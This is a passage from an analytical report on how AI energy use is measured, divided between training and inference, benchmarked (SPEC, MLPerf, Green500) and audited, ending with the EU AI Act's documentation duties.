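Financial accounts give some idea of how a developer divides its computing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 computing spending included about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers.

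A breakdown of spending is a poor substitute for a breakdown of electricity use, because the price of a chip-hour varies. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point to $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter that cost well above Anthropic's long-term rates. They also note that the filing does not show how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity is in use.

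A protocol could instead split the energy according to chip-hours, metered energy or number of operations. We can test all three methods on Olmo 3 32B Think, because one group of GPUs generated answers during reinforcement learning while another updated the model. Together, the two groups used 98.0 megawatt-hours. Suppose the first group had been serving customers, so that only the second group's work was training.

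| Rule | Ratio of training to serving | Assigned to training (MWh) | Assigned to serving (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 27,400 to 68,500 | 28.0 | 70.0 |
| Metered energy | 12.1 to 85.8 | 12.1 | 85.8 |
| Operations | about 3 to 1 | 73.5 | 24.5 |

The operations ratio assumes that both groups processed the same number of tokens. Updating a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. If the first group generated answers that the second never used, the ratio would be lower.

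The share of energy assigned to training varies by a factor of six, depending on how the energy is divided. Dividing it by operation count gives the worst result here, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory and so use far more energy per operation. Dividing it by chip-hours assigns too much to the GPUs that updated the model, because they were mostly waiting.

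Metered energy is the best rule when the jobs run on separate servers, provided the meters cover whole servers. The table's figures instead use AI2's fixed factor to account for equipment other than GPUs. If each server drew 2.5 kilowatts plus 1.25 times the power of its GPUs, as in the earlier calibration example, training's share would rise from 12% to 18%, still well below the 29% based on chip-hours.

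When the same servers generate text for customers and for reinforcement learning, no meter can separate the energy used for each. Splitting the energy in proportion to tokens is reasonable because the work is so similar. If a group of servers uses 50 megawatt-hours in a day and generates 8 billion tokens for customers and 2 billion for training, 10 megawatt-hours count as training. This may be a little low if the training answers are longer, since each token in a long answer takes more computation.

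At least one leading developer evidently thinks it can disclose a broad division of its computing, though developers may object that any such division reveals their strategy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making the allocation of computing a public measure, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.

A developer could also underreport training energy by subtracting what its servers would have used while idle. Suppose it keeps 1,000 servers for daytime customers and uses them for training during eight quiet hours at night. At 8.5 kilowatts each, they use 68 megawatt-hours. The developer might argue that they would have drawn 4 kilowatts each in active idle anyway, and attribute only the extra 36 megawatt-hours to training. If its inference account covers only the hours spent serving customers, the other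 32 megawatt-hours appear in neither account. The protocol should attribute all 68 megawatt-hours to training, and require the accounts for every job, together with any unassigned idle energy, to add up to the total on the site's meter.

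## Inference energy

A developer that separates training energy from the energy used to serve customers can report both. But the rules for measuring training don't work well for inference, which has no final step and no steady load.

Von Kistowski, Lange and colleagues (2018) report in *Measuring and Benchmarking Power Consumption and Energy Efficiency* that operators of ordinary data centres keep so much spare capacity for bursts of demand that the average load is between 10% and 50%.

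A server's energy per token depends on its load because of batching. To generate a token, an accelerator has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve every request in the batch. Suppose an AI server handles a single request at 120 tokens per second and draws 4.8 kilowatts, which is 40 joules per token. With 400 requests in the batch, it generates 50 tokens per second for each, or 20,000 in total, and draws 8.5 kilowatts, which is 0.43 joules per token.

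Requests also vary widely in length. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports a median chat prompt of 750 to 1,050 tokens and a median answer of 80 to 105. The median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which writes and tests code by calling a model repeatedly, has 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens.

An inference workload has to be a stream of requests with stated lengths and arrival times, and the averaging window has to include both quiet and busy hours.

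### Prompts, tokens and completed tasks

Providers and researchers divide the energy of a service in three ways:

- energy per prompt: total energy divided by the number of prompts that users send;
- energy per token: total energy divided by the number of tokens, which may or may not include the input;
- energy per completed task: total energy, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks the system finishes correctly.

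Energy per prompt is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends heavily on which average the provider chooses. The service in this table is invented, though its energy figures are close to published estimates.

| Type of request | Share of prompts | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Energy per 1,000 prompts (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 80% | 0.25 | 200 |
| Long reasoning | 18% | 4 | 720 |
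| Coding agent | 2% | 150 | 3,000 |
| All requests | 100% | 3.92 (mean) | 3,920 |

The median prompt uses 0.25 watt-hours, about a sixteenth of the mean. Prompts to agents make up 2% of the total but account for 77% of the energy. If their share doubled, replacing short chats, the mean energy per prompt would rise by 76%, while the median would remain 0.25 watt-hours.

Energy per token is more useful for comparing servers, but it favours models that give long answers. A model that answers a question in 2,000 tokens can use less energy per token than one that answers in 200, but more energy in total.

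Energy per completed task includes the energy used in failed attempts. If one system uses 20 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, each success takes 50 watt-hours on average. A system that uses 35 watt-hours per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time takes about 44. Buyers would most like to have this figure, but it requires agreement on the tasks and on what counts as success, so it suits benchmarks better than reports on a live service.

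### SPEC's graduated loads

SPEC's method for throughput benchmarks accounts for varying demand. The control software first runs the server as fast as it can to find its maximum throughput. SPECpower_ssj2008 does this three times and averages the last two results. The software then measures power at 100%, 90%, and so on down to 10% of that throughput, and finally at active idle. This descending order ensures that the server has just done real work when the idle measurement begins.

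The load levels are percentages of maximum throughput because processor utilisation means different things on different machines. In SPEC's example, a server that can process 55,555 transactions an hour has to process 11,111 an hour at the 20% level, even if its measured processor utilisation is 15% or 35%. The software sends requests at random intervals, so a light load consists of short bursts with gaps between them, as it would under real use. By default, each measurement lasts 120 seconds, with 15 seconds at the same load before and after it.

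If all levels are weighted equally, the overall score is the sum of the throughputs divided by the sum of the power readings. The table applies this to the AI server from the batching example, with five levels to keep it short.

| Load | Tokens per second | Power (kW) | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 8.5 | 2.35 |
| 75% | 15,000 | 7.6 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 6.6 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 5.4 | 0.93 |
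| Active idle | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Sum and overall score | 50,000 | 32.1 | 1.56 |

The overall score is 50,000 ÷ 32,100, or 1.56 tokens per joule, a third below the result at full load. SPEC's sample result for a small server shows a similar drop, from 1,601 operations per second per watt at full load to 1,064 overall.

SPEC also lets benchmark owners weight the levels unequally, and the choice of weights greatly affects the result for AI services. This server would generate 1.76 tokens per joule if it spent half its hours at 75% load and half at 50%, but only 0.53 if it spent half at 25% and half in active idle. Publishing the whole table is better than publishing one score because readers can then apply the weights that match their own service.

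The method needs two changes before it suits AI. One is a response-time limit. The server reaches 20,000 tokens per second only by serving 400 users at 50 tokens per second each. If the rules required 100 tokens per second for each user, it might handle only 100 users at once. Its maximum would then be 10,000 tokens per second, which the table lists as half load, and it would use 55% more energy per token than at 20,000.

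The other option is to measure for longer. At 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes 200 seconds, so it wouldn't fit in SPEC's 120-second interval. Von Kistowski and colleagues designed the method for small units of work, but they let testers adjust the duration.

Even with these changes, a test on one server would provide little information about how well an operator manages a fleet. At half load, 100 of these servers draw 660 kilowatts. If the operator sends all the requests to 50 of them, running at full load, and leaves the rest in active idle, the total is 625 kilowatts. If the other 50 can do different work, the service accounts for only 425 kilowatts. A graduated test is therefore a good basis for rating a server's efficiency, but measuring the energy a service uses requires readings from the fleet's own meters.

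### Public benchmarks for inference

MLPerf's inference power tests use PTDaemon, SPEC's software for controlling power analysers. MLCommons' *Power Measurement* lists a suitable new analyser at around $3,000, which is not much of an obstacle for a company that can afford an AI server. The analyser measures the whole server's power during the test. If the test takes less than 60 seconds, the software repeats it until it has a minute of readings. The result is in samples per joule, where a sample is one item to process, such as an image or a question.

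Tschand and colleagues report 111.4 joules per sample for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a data-centre system. They assume a median of 292 tokens per sample, which gives 0.38 joules per token, close to the figure for the invented server at full load. In the older ResNet test, classifying an image takes less than a hundredth of a joule. Efficiency on the two language-generation tests rose more than a hundredfold in about a year, so a result can go out of date within months.

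Many of the results Tschand and colleagues compare come from MLPerf's offline tests, in which the system has all its requests at the start and can batch them as efficiently as possible. MLPerf's server tests are closer to a chat service because requests arrive at random times and the system must meet a response-time limit. But MLPerf measures power during the active part of the test, so neither type of test includes the energy of servers held in reserve.

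AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares models instead of machines. It runs each model on Nvidia H100s with a batch size of one, measures mainly GPU energy, and awards stars. Its organisers suggest adding 30% for processors and memory and applying a PUE of 1.2. Fortune (2025) reported results for reasoning models over 1,000 queries. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models used 9,462 watt-hours with reasoning on, more than 500 times the roughly 18 it used with reasoning off. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 8,504 watt-hours at its high reasoning setting and 5,313 at its low one.

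A batch size of one makes the test easy to repeat, but it greatly overstates the energy an efficient operator would use. The ranking may not hold for large batches, because a server handling a single request uses much of its energy fetching parameters.

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark also uses data-centre GPUs but simulates a working service, with steady demand and realistic batching. It measures GPU energy per request. When MIT Technology Review used these figures, it doubled them to account for cooling and other equipment.

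The measurement method can affect reported inference energy more than the choice of model does. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two measurement approaches gave about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, or 1.7 and 0.28 watt-hours per prompt. Different batch sizes probably explain much of this sixfold gap.

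These benchmarks can test only models that researchers can run themselves. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, estimates the energy of closed models by matching them to open models with similar observed performance. The estimates include host servers, idle capacity and cooling. They use the same number of tokens per chat or agent session for every model, so the comparison leaves out differences in how many tokens each model needs for the same job.

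### Google's figure for Gemini

Outside estimates for a chat prompt had ranged from about 0.3 watt-hours to nearly 7 when Google published its own measurement in August 2025. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, describe the method in unusual detail:

1. List every model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts.
2. Match each model to its computing jobs and the machines that run them.
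3. Record the power of those machines at their power supplies, with separate hourly averages for the accelerators and for the host's processors and memory.
4. Multiply power by the time each machine is allocated to the model, including idle time, and then by the PUE of the data-centre campus.
5. Divide the energy by the number of prompts over the same period, which is at least a day.

The boundary leaves out users' devices, the internet outside the data centre, model training and data storage. It also leaves out the data centre's internal network, whose energy use Elsworth and colleagues estimate to be negligible for text prompts.

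They also calculated a narrower figure to imitate earlier benchmarks. It counts only the energy the accelerators use while working, and it uses data from the most efficient tenth of data centres.

| Component, May 2025 | Broad boundary (Wh) | Narrow boundary (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | not counted |
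| Building overhead | 0.02 | not counted |
| Median text prompt | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The broad figure is 2.4 times the narrow one for the same service in the same month. Of the 0.14 watt-hour difference, 0.10 watt-hours come from equipment and idle time, and 0.04 from the choice of data centres.

The weak point is the median. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and find the one that serves the middle prompt. The published figure is that model's average, so it doesn't show how much energy the models ranked above it use. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, from little-used models or with many tokens, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would raise the mean. That is a fair reason for describing a typical prompt this way, but anyone estimating the service's total energy needs to know about those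 prompts.

This kind of median can also change sharply when the mix of models shifts slightly. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 5. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the median falls from 5 to 0.2, while the mean falls by less than 4%. Google reports that its median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies a median of nearly 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. Those gains may be entirely real, but without the mean, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from prompts moving to a model that uses less energy.

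Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, whose earlier estimates Google had cited, objected that Google compared its median with their averages. According to PC Gamer, they also criticised Google for not sharing the figures behind the median. This criticism is largely right, because the paper explains how Google built the median but doesn't give each model's average or share of prompts. PC Gamer also points out that Google's figures leave out image and video generation. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that Google never precisely defines a prompt.

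Ren and de Vries-Gao also objected to Google's use of market-based carbon accounting, and Ren objected to the omission of water used in generating electricity. Neither objection affects Google's energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replied that accusing Google of "hiding" information wrongly suggested deliberate concealment.

The Decoder argued that a small figure for one prompt distracts from the billions of prompts that Google processes. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's total electricity use reached a record in 2025, even though its data centres became more efficient. To answer The Decoder's objection, a provider would have to publish the total as well as the per-prompt figure.

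### Reasoning models and agents

Other providers have disclosed less. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he gave no method or measurement boundary. Mistral reported emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token answer but gave no energy figure. Google's 2026 environmental report repeated the 33-fold improvement, according to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. In late October 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures from Google and OpenAI.

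In 2026, Microsoft researchers used a framework to estimate inference energy under production-like conditions. According to IntuitionLabs, they found a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and about 3.91 watt-hours for a long reasoning answer. The second figure is nearly 13 times the first, so even a well-measured figure for ordinary chat is a poor guide to the energy use of a service where many users turn reasoning on.

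For agents, the best evidence comes from users' own logs. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. The per-prompt estimate is about 600 times Google's median for a chat prompt.

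The token counts come from the logs, but Anthropic doesn't publish the energy used per token. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, in which the model reuses stored results for text it has already processed. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices, and tested 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits. He is also a heavy user. His median session used about 600 watt-hours, while Couch (2026) estimated 41 watt-hours for his own median session in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*.

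Energy per token can also be misleading. In these logs, Hausfather's 170 kilowatt-hours work out to 0.19 joules per token, while a chat exchange of about 1,000 tokens that uses 0.24 watt-hours works out to 0.86 joules per token. By that measure, the agent looks more than four times as efficient as the chatbot, because nearly all its tokens are cache reads, which use little energy.

Estimates of agents' total energy use can also differ widely. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) studied coding agents for which cache reads made up 94.8% of tokens. Its energy estimate, which counts cached and fresh tokens separately, was about 25 times that of EcoLogits, a public calculator. In *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), the agent that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy, probably because it took less of its input from the cache.

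More elaborate agents don't always perform well enough to justify their extra energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several designs on software tasks. The setup without an agent used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent setup in none. However, the multi-agent setup was the most accurate at detecting security flaws, so comparing energy alone would have missed its main advantage.

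Agents complicate the measurement boundary too, because they run commands between model calls. *Where Does the Energy Go?* measured a server running coding tasks and found that GPU readings missed about 44% of its energy. While the agent ran tests, the GPU's power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPU stayed busy. If those tests run on a customer's laptop, the provider's meters won't record the energy they use.

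### What an inference report must specify

A provider's report should separate at least ordinary chat, long reasoning, agents, and image or video generation. For each of these, it should give the mean energy per prompt, with the median alongside if the provider wants to describe a typical user. It also needs to state the following:

- request mix: the share of prompts of each type, and what counts as a prompt. Suppose a rival of the invented service uses 0.30, 5 and 170 watt-hours for chat, reasoning and agents, more than the invented service in every case. If its mix is 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%, its mean is only 1.6 watt-hours, against 3.92. With the same mix as the invented service, it would be 4.54.
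- output lengths: the mean and the 90th percentile for each type, including reasoning text that the user never sees. The report should count fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately.
- response-time limit: how soon the first token must arrive and how fast the rest must follow. In the server example, doubling the required speed raised energy per token by 55%.
- load level: throughput as a percentage of the maximum the servers can reach within that limit, and how many hours they spent at each level. At 25% load, the invented server uses two and a half times as much energy per token as at full load.
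- idle share: how much of the energy went to machines with no requests, and how the provider divides reserve capacity among its services. If 1,000 busy servers draw 7.6 kilowatts each and 200 in reserve draw 4, the reserve adds about 10%.
- averaging period: the dates, with energy and prompts counted over the same period. Google's minimum of one day covers the daily cycle but could fall on a quiet Sunday. Four full weeks would include weekends in their normal proportion, and a new report every quarter would keep up with changes in models and software.

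A common benchmark could hold the first three items constant and measure at several loads, as SPEC does. It would compare servers and software fairly, but only data from the live service can show how much capacity a provider keeps idle and how its customers behave.

Providers may object that the request mix and the number of prompts are commercially sensitive. They could publish percentages and averages without revealing the number of prompts, and readers could still compare the same type of request across companies. However, readers would need either the number of prompts or the total energy to work out how much electricity the whole service uses.

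## What would make a reported figure auditable

A provider could publish its request mix, idle share and total energy, and readers would still have to take the numbers on trust. Checking them depends on more than good meters, and it helps to keep four properties of a figure apart:

- measured: it comes from a meter, not from a data sheet or an assumption;
- reproducible: someone who repeats the work gets about the same number;
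- comparable: it has the same workload, averaging window and measurement boundary as another figure;
- auditable: an independent party can check it against evidence, under stated rules.

L-CSC's winning Green500 score in November 2014 was extrapolated from measurements of two servers, because Rohr and colleagues had only one meter of the required accuracy. Anyone with access to the cluster could have reproduced the run. But the score wasn't comparable with the three that overtook it the following June, because those operators had measured only a period of low power. Nobody will reproduce Olmo 3's pre-training, but an auditor could still check its energy figure against the power logs of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2).

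### The case for a common protocol

The argument that a common protocol would make AI energy figures auditable has four premises:

1. Common rules take away the developer's choice of what, when and how to measure.
2. Someone outside the company can inspect the evidence behind the figure.
3. That person can check the figure against a quantity the developer doesn't control.
4. Developers have a reason or a duty to take part.

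A reported figure is auditable only if all four conditions hold. Without rules, an auditor has no standard to apply, and without evidence there is nothing to examine. Without an outside quantity to compare against, the auditor can confirm only that the developer added up its own readings correctly. A protocol can set rules and require evidence, but it can't make anyone submit, so participation is the condition most likely to fail.

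### How much discretion rules remove

The Green500's organisers updated its official run rules in 2010 and adopted new measurement methods in 2013 and 2016, because operators could obey the old 20% rule and still choose to measure a flattering stretch of the run. *Trends in Energy-Efficient Supercomputing* (Feng, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes another fix. A site may tune a second Linpack run for efficiency, but that run must use the same full machine and problem size as the run tuned for speed, so that an operator can't run the efficiency test on only its best few racks.

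Sites can still choose their measurement level, and this can matter at the top of the list. In November 2020 an Nvidia machine led the Green500 at 26.20 gigaflops per watt, and MN-3, built by Preferred Networks, came second at 26.04. MN-3 was first among the machines measured at Level 3, so Nvidia must have used a lower level. The gap was 0.6%, while the rules allow a meter error of 2% at Level 2 and 5% at Level 1.

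The greatest freedom was in choosing whether to measure at all. Scogland and colleagues counted 267 power figures on the November 2014 list, of which only 34 were measurements and 233 were estimates. The count of estimates may be slightly muddled, because subtracting 267 from the list's 500 machines also gives 233. *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives later counts.

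| List | Measured figures | Share of the 500 machines | Level 1 | Level 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 34 | 7% | 28 | 6 |
| June 2021 | 182 | 36% | 139 | 42 |

The levels for 2021 add up to 181, one short of the total. Bates and colleagues put the other 318 machines under "derived", which probably includes those with no power figure at all. The number at Level 2 or 3 rose from 23 in June 2018 to 42 three years later. That is real progress for a voluntary scheme, but nearly two-thirds of the list still had no measurement in the scheme's fourteenth year.

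When the measurement rules change, old and new figures may no longer be comparable. *Green500* (2026), a paper about the Kuma cluster, describes a good way to handle this. Kuma's operators used the power distribution units in the racks for a Level 2 entry in November 2024, and separate energy meters for a Level 3 entry a year later. They kept the rack units recording during the second campaign so they could compare the two methods on the same runs. Comparing the two published entries would not have isolated the effect of the meters, because the operators had updated the operating system and the GPU driver in between.

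A protocol for AI could remove the largest disagreements by setting a single definition of "training", since the choice of definition changes Olmo 3's total by a factor of seven. Smaller choices would remain, such as how to estimate the energy use of an unmetered network, and developers would probably find others that the protocol didn't cover. It would therefore need an organisation to keep revising it, as the Green500 has had.

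### Who inspects the evidence

According to TOP500, the Green500 team continued to evaluate and approve power data after the two lists merged in 2016. For some systems, the organisers ask whoever supplied the information to put them in direct contact with the site. TOP500 also reserves the right to verify Linpack results independently.

The evidence they receive is uneven. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre told Bates and colleagues that the free-form box on the submission page was inadequate for a report and its supporting files. *The Green500* (Feng, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports that some sites had submitted a power figure without indicating how they obtained it, and that the team was asking them why. An outsider can't audit such a figure, however good the rules are.

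SPEC has more control over the evidence, because testers must use its software and a power analyser it has accepted. As Scogland and colleagues point out, this gives excellent accuracy on a single server but doesn't scale to a supercomputer. SPEC's committees, which include employees of competing companies, review results before publication and can also act afterwards. In 2024 SPEC added a notice to more than 2,600 published processor results, because an Intel compiler contained an optimisation built around the code of one test program. Those results concerned speed, not power, but a similar sanction would suit an energy figure found to break the rules.

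MLPerf's public logs come closest to what an AI protocol needs. Submitters convert their readings to a standard format, and MLPerf's software calculates the energy from them, so a reader can repeat the calculation. Submitters must also describe their cooling, power management and environmental conditions, according to Tschand and colleagues. A committee reviews each submission, and MLPerf Power's designers include employees of Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Meta. Such rivals know how much power a machine should draw and have a motive to catch an implausible claim.

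Even so, the readings come from the submitter's own sensors. A reviewer might notice a reading too low to power a server's fans, but not one that is 5% too low.

A real run would produce a manageable amount of data. If 2,000 servers each logged a reading every five minutes for 60 days, the roughly 35 million readings would fit on a memory stick. The developer could also send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the run. It would let the auditor detect later changes to the log, but it wouldn't prove that the sensors were accurate.

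### Checking the total against accelerator-hours

An auditor who can't repeat a training run needs another way to check the reported total. In the invented run of 16,000 accelerators, the computing equipment used 26,640 megawatt-hours over 23.04 million accelerator-hours, an average of 1.16 kilowatts per accelerator. The auditor can test a few of the servers and compare this average with their idle and maximum power per accelerator.

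Suppose a server in tests draws 4.0 kilowatts in active idle and 9.5 kilowatts with all eight accelerators at their rated power. The network and storage add a constant 0.09 kilowatts per accelerator.

| State of the machines | Power per server (kW) | Power per accelerator, with network and storage (kW) | Energy over 60 days (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active idle throughout | 4.0 | 0.59 | 13,680 |
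| As reported | 8.5 | 1.16 | 26,640 |
| Rated power throughout | 9.5 | 1.28 | 29,520 |

The reported total is plausible, but so is any other total between 13,680 and 29,520, so a developer could leave out almost half of the energy and still report a plausible total.

Job logs narrow the range considerably. If they show that the cluster trained for 92% of the hours and stood idle for the rest, and tests show that each accelerator draws between 550 and 700 watts in training, the average power must be between 1.05 and 1.23 kilowatts. That puts the total between about 24,300 and 28,300 megawatt-hours, and the check would catch an omission of more than about 9%.

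An outsider can apply the same arithmetic to published figures without seeing any meter readings, although the invented servers are only a rough guide to real ones. Excluding building overhead, Olmo 3's pre-training comes to 1.13 kilowatts per GPU, inside the narrower range. Meta's Llama 4 and IBM's Granite both come to 0.70, far too low for whole servers in full training, as expected when the calculation starts from the rated power of the chips alone. Writer's figure for Palmyra X5 is 0.40, less than the invented servers draw when idle.

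Power per accelerator can't reveal missing hours, though. If the developer left out 12 of the 60 days, it would report 21,312 megawatt-hours over 18.43 million accelerator-hours, which is still 1.16 kilowatts per accelerator. The number of operations can help detect the omission. The full run performs 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations if each accelerator averages 400 trillion per second. To perform that many in 48 days, each would have to average 500 trillion. A very good team might achieve this on H100s, so the higher rate would give the auditor reason to ask about missing hours but wouldn't prove that any were left out.

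### Utility bills and cloud records

A utility's meter is better evidence because the developer doesn't control it. The invented site should use 30,636 megawatt-hours over the run, including cooling and conversion losses. Meters for large customers usually record consumption at least every hour, so the auditor can ask for the readings for the exact period and add any electricity generated on the site. Monthly bills are less useful because a run from 10 March to 8 May lasts 60 days, but the bills for those three months cover 92.

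The developer would then have to show that the energy for the training run, other jobs, idle machines and building overhead adds up to the utility's total, within the accuracy of the meters. If the developer understates the training run's energy, some electricity will be unaccounted for unless the developer assigns it to another job. The auditor therefore has to see the accounts for every job.

This works well when a run has a site to itself. On a shared campus that draws 200 megawatts, the invented run would account for 21.3 megawatts. Understating it by 5% would hide about 1.1 megawatts, or 0.5% of the campus total, and errors in the other tenants' accounts could easily be larger. The auditor would need meter readings for the hall that housed the run.

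Developers who rent their machines also have invoices. The invoice for the invented run would list 2,000 servers for 1,440 hours, or 2.88 million server-hours, so an auditor could easily see the 12 missing days. The provider has no reason to undercount the hours, and the developer would not want to pay for extra ones. Customers often pay for reserved machines even when they are idle, but an energy account should include those machines anyway. The invoice is weaker evidence if the provider has a stake in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. Developers who own their clusters have no invoice for machine hours, only purchase records that show how many chips they bought.

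### Whether developers would take part

The supercomputer lists increasingly omit the machines that matter most for AI. Only 27 systems were new on the November 2026 list, or 5.4% of the total. Rao and Chien found an average of 48 per list over the two years to November 2024, and The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 in November 2025. TOP500's announcement doesn't explain the fall, but 翁 (2026) writes in a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, that the organisers linked it to new hardware going into large AI clusters.

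The report also cites Epoch AI's estimates that the world's installed AI computing equals more than 15 million H100s and that five American cloud companies control about 71% of it. Eagle, a Microsoft machine that ranked seventh in June 2026, has 14,400 H100s, judging by its core count. The installed total therefore equals more than a thousand Eagles, and very little of it has ever appeared on the list.

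TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) also gives no power figure for Eagle, the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud company. It gives one for each of the other nine.

Like AI companies, some supercomputing sites leave figures unreported. The Next Platform notes that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and the Chinese national laboratories don't submit Linpack results, even if they run the test when installing a machine. Many sites that do submit results leave out the power. Feng and colleagues counted 41 submissions from 2020 without a power figure and 12 with one. Rao and Chien found missing power figures surprisingly high on the list, between ranks 26 and 100.

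*The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Linpack has become a distraction for privately held clusters, but cost is not a convincing excuse. Five hours on 16,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would cost $160,000, compared with about $46 million for the hypothetical training run at the same rate. Lack of skill is not the obstacle either, because Facebook and Nvidia had both made Level 2 or Level 3 submissions by June 2021.

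The Japanese research institute RIKEN noticed a way to improve its cooling while preparing a Level 3 submission. The Swiss centre said Level 3 was no harder than the lower levels, but a Fujitsu plant called it too difficult for its infrastructure. Los Alamos National Laboratory found the methodology useful but intimidating for newcomers, and had to ask vendors whether its meters met the requirements. Clearer instructions would help sites like these.

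They would do less for AI developers, who mainly lack an incentive to report. A site that submits to the Green500 might win, and a good score helps its supplier sell machines. Publishing an energy account offers neither benefit, and the company with the largest model would attract headlines for the largest number, which it could avoid by not reporting. MLPerf's training power tests do offer a chance to win, but they still attracted only about one submitter per round before the results apparently stopped.

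In 2020 the Green500's organisers asked whether power reporting should be mandatory for the TOP500, and the Fujitsu plant said it should. A mandate would make the lists more complete, but a site that objected could leave. AI developers have even less to lose by not reporting, since they have no ranking of training energy to drop out of. They will probably report in large numbers only if governments or major customers require it.

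### Confidentiality and independent assurance

Developers' strongest objection to publishing energy figures is that rivals could use them to estimate the scale of their computing. Suppose the invented developer published its 26,640 megawatt-hours. A rival who assumed between 1.05 and 1.23 kilowatts per accelerator could work out that the run took 22 to 25 million accelerator-hours. If the rival also assumed 300 to 450 trillion operations per second per accelerator, it would estimate that training took about 2.3 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

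A total energy figure would give rivals real but rough information, and they already have estimates of the same kind. Epoch AI made one for Grok 4 without xAI's help. Publishing the total after the model's release would further reduce the harm. A breakdown by training stage is more sensitive because it would show how much a company had invested in reinforcement learning, which a developer could reasonably want to keep private.

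Publishing a range is the simplest compromise. The invented developer might report that its run used between 20,000 and 40,000 megawatt-hours. It could also give the exact power per accelerator, 1.16 kilowatts, without revealing the size of the run. Readers couldn't rank two developers in the same range, but they could add up the midpoints for ten companies and probably get a fair total, because some errors would cancel.

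Companies can easily publish a range, but someone has to see the exact figure to check it. One option is for companies to file the figure confidentially with a public body, which could compare companies and publish industry-wide totals. This would protect most secrets, but the public would depend on that body's competence, and it would need staff who understand both power meters and training clusters.

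The other option is to hire an independent firm, as companies do for their financial accounts. Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they make enquiries, test some records and state that they found nothing to suggest the figure is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test much more and give an opinion that the figure is right in all important respects. Only reasonable assurance seems worth much for a training run, because a quick review would probably miss an abandoned run or a misclassified job. The auditor should inspect calibration certificates, compare randomly chosen hours with the job logs, and reconcile the total with the utility's readings.

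The developer chooses and pays the auditing firm, which gives the firm a conflict of interest. A lenient audit would be easier to spot if the firm had to publish the rules it applied, the tests it ran and the size of any difference it couldn't explain. None of these disclosures would reveal the model's size or the developer's methods.

Outside review of AI energy figures has been limited. MLPerf's committee has checked training energy measurements, but only for benchmarks, which are much smaller than a frontier run. Mistral's study received more scrutiny than any other developer's figures, but it gave no energy total. Google's own staff measured the energy of Gemini prompts, and AI2's own researchers measured Olmo 3's energy use. No developer seems to have published an independently assured energy total for a frontier training run.

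## Legal duties and standards for AI energy reports

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document how much energy the models use. The companies don't have to publish the figure, and the Act doesn't set a method for measuring it.

### What providers must document

A provider has to keep technical documentation for each model and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. In the final text (Better Regulation, 2024), the list includes the computing used to train the model, such as the number of operations, the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

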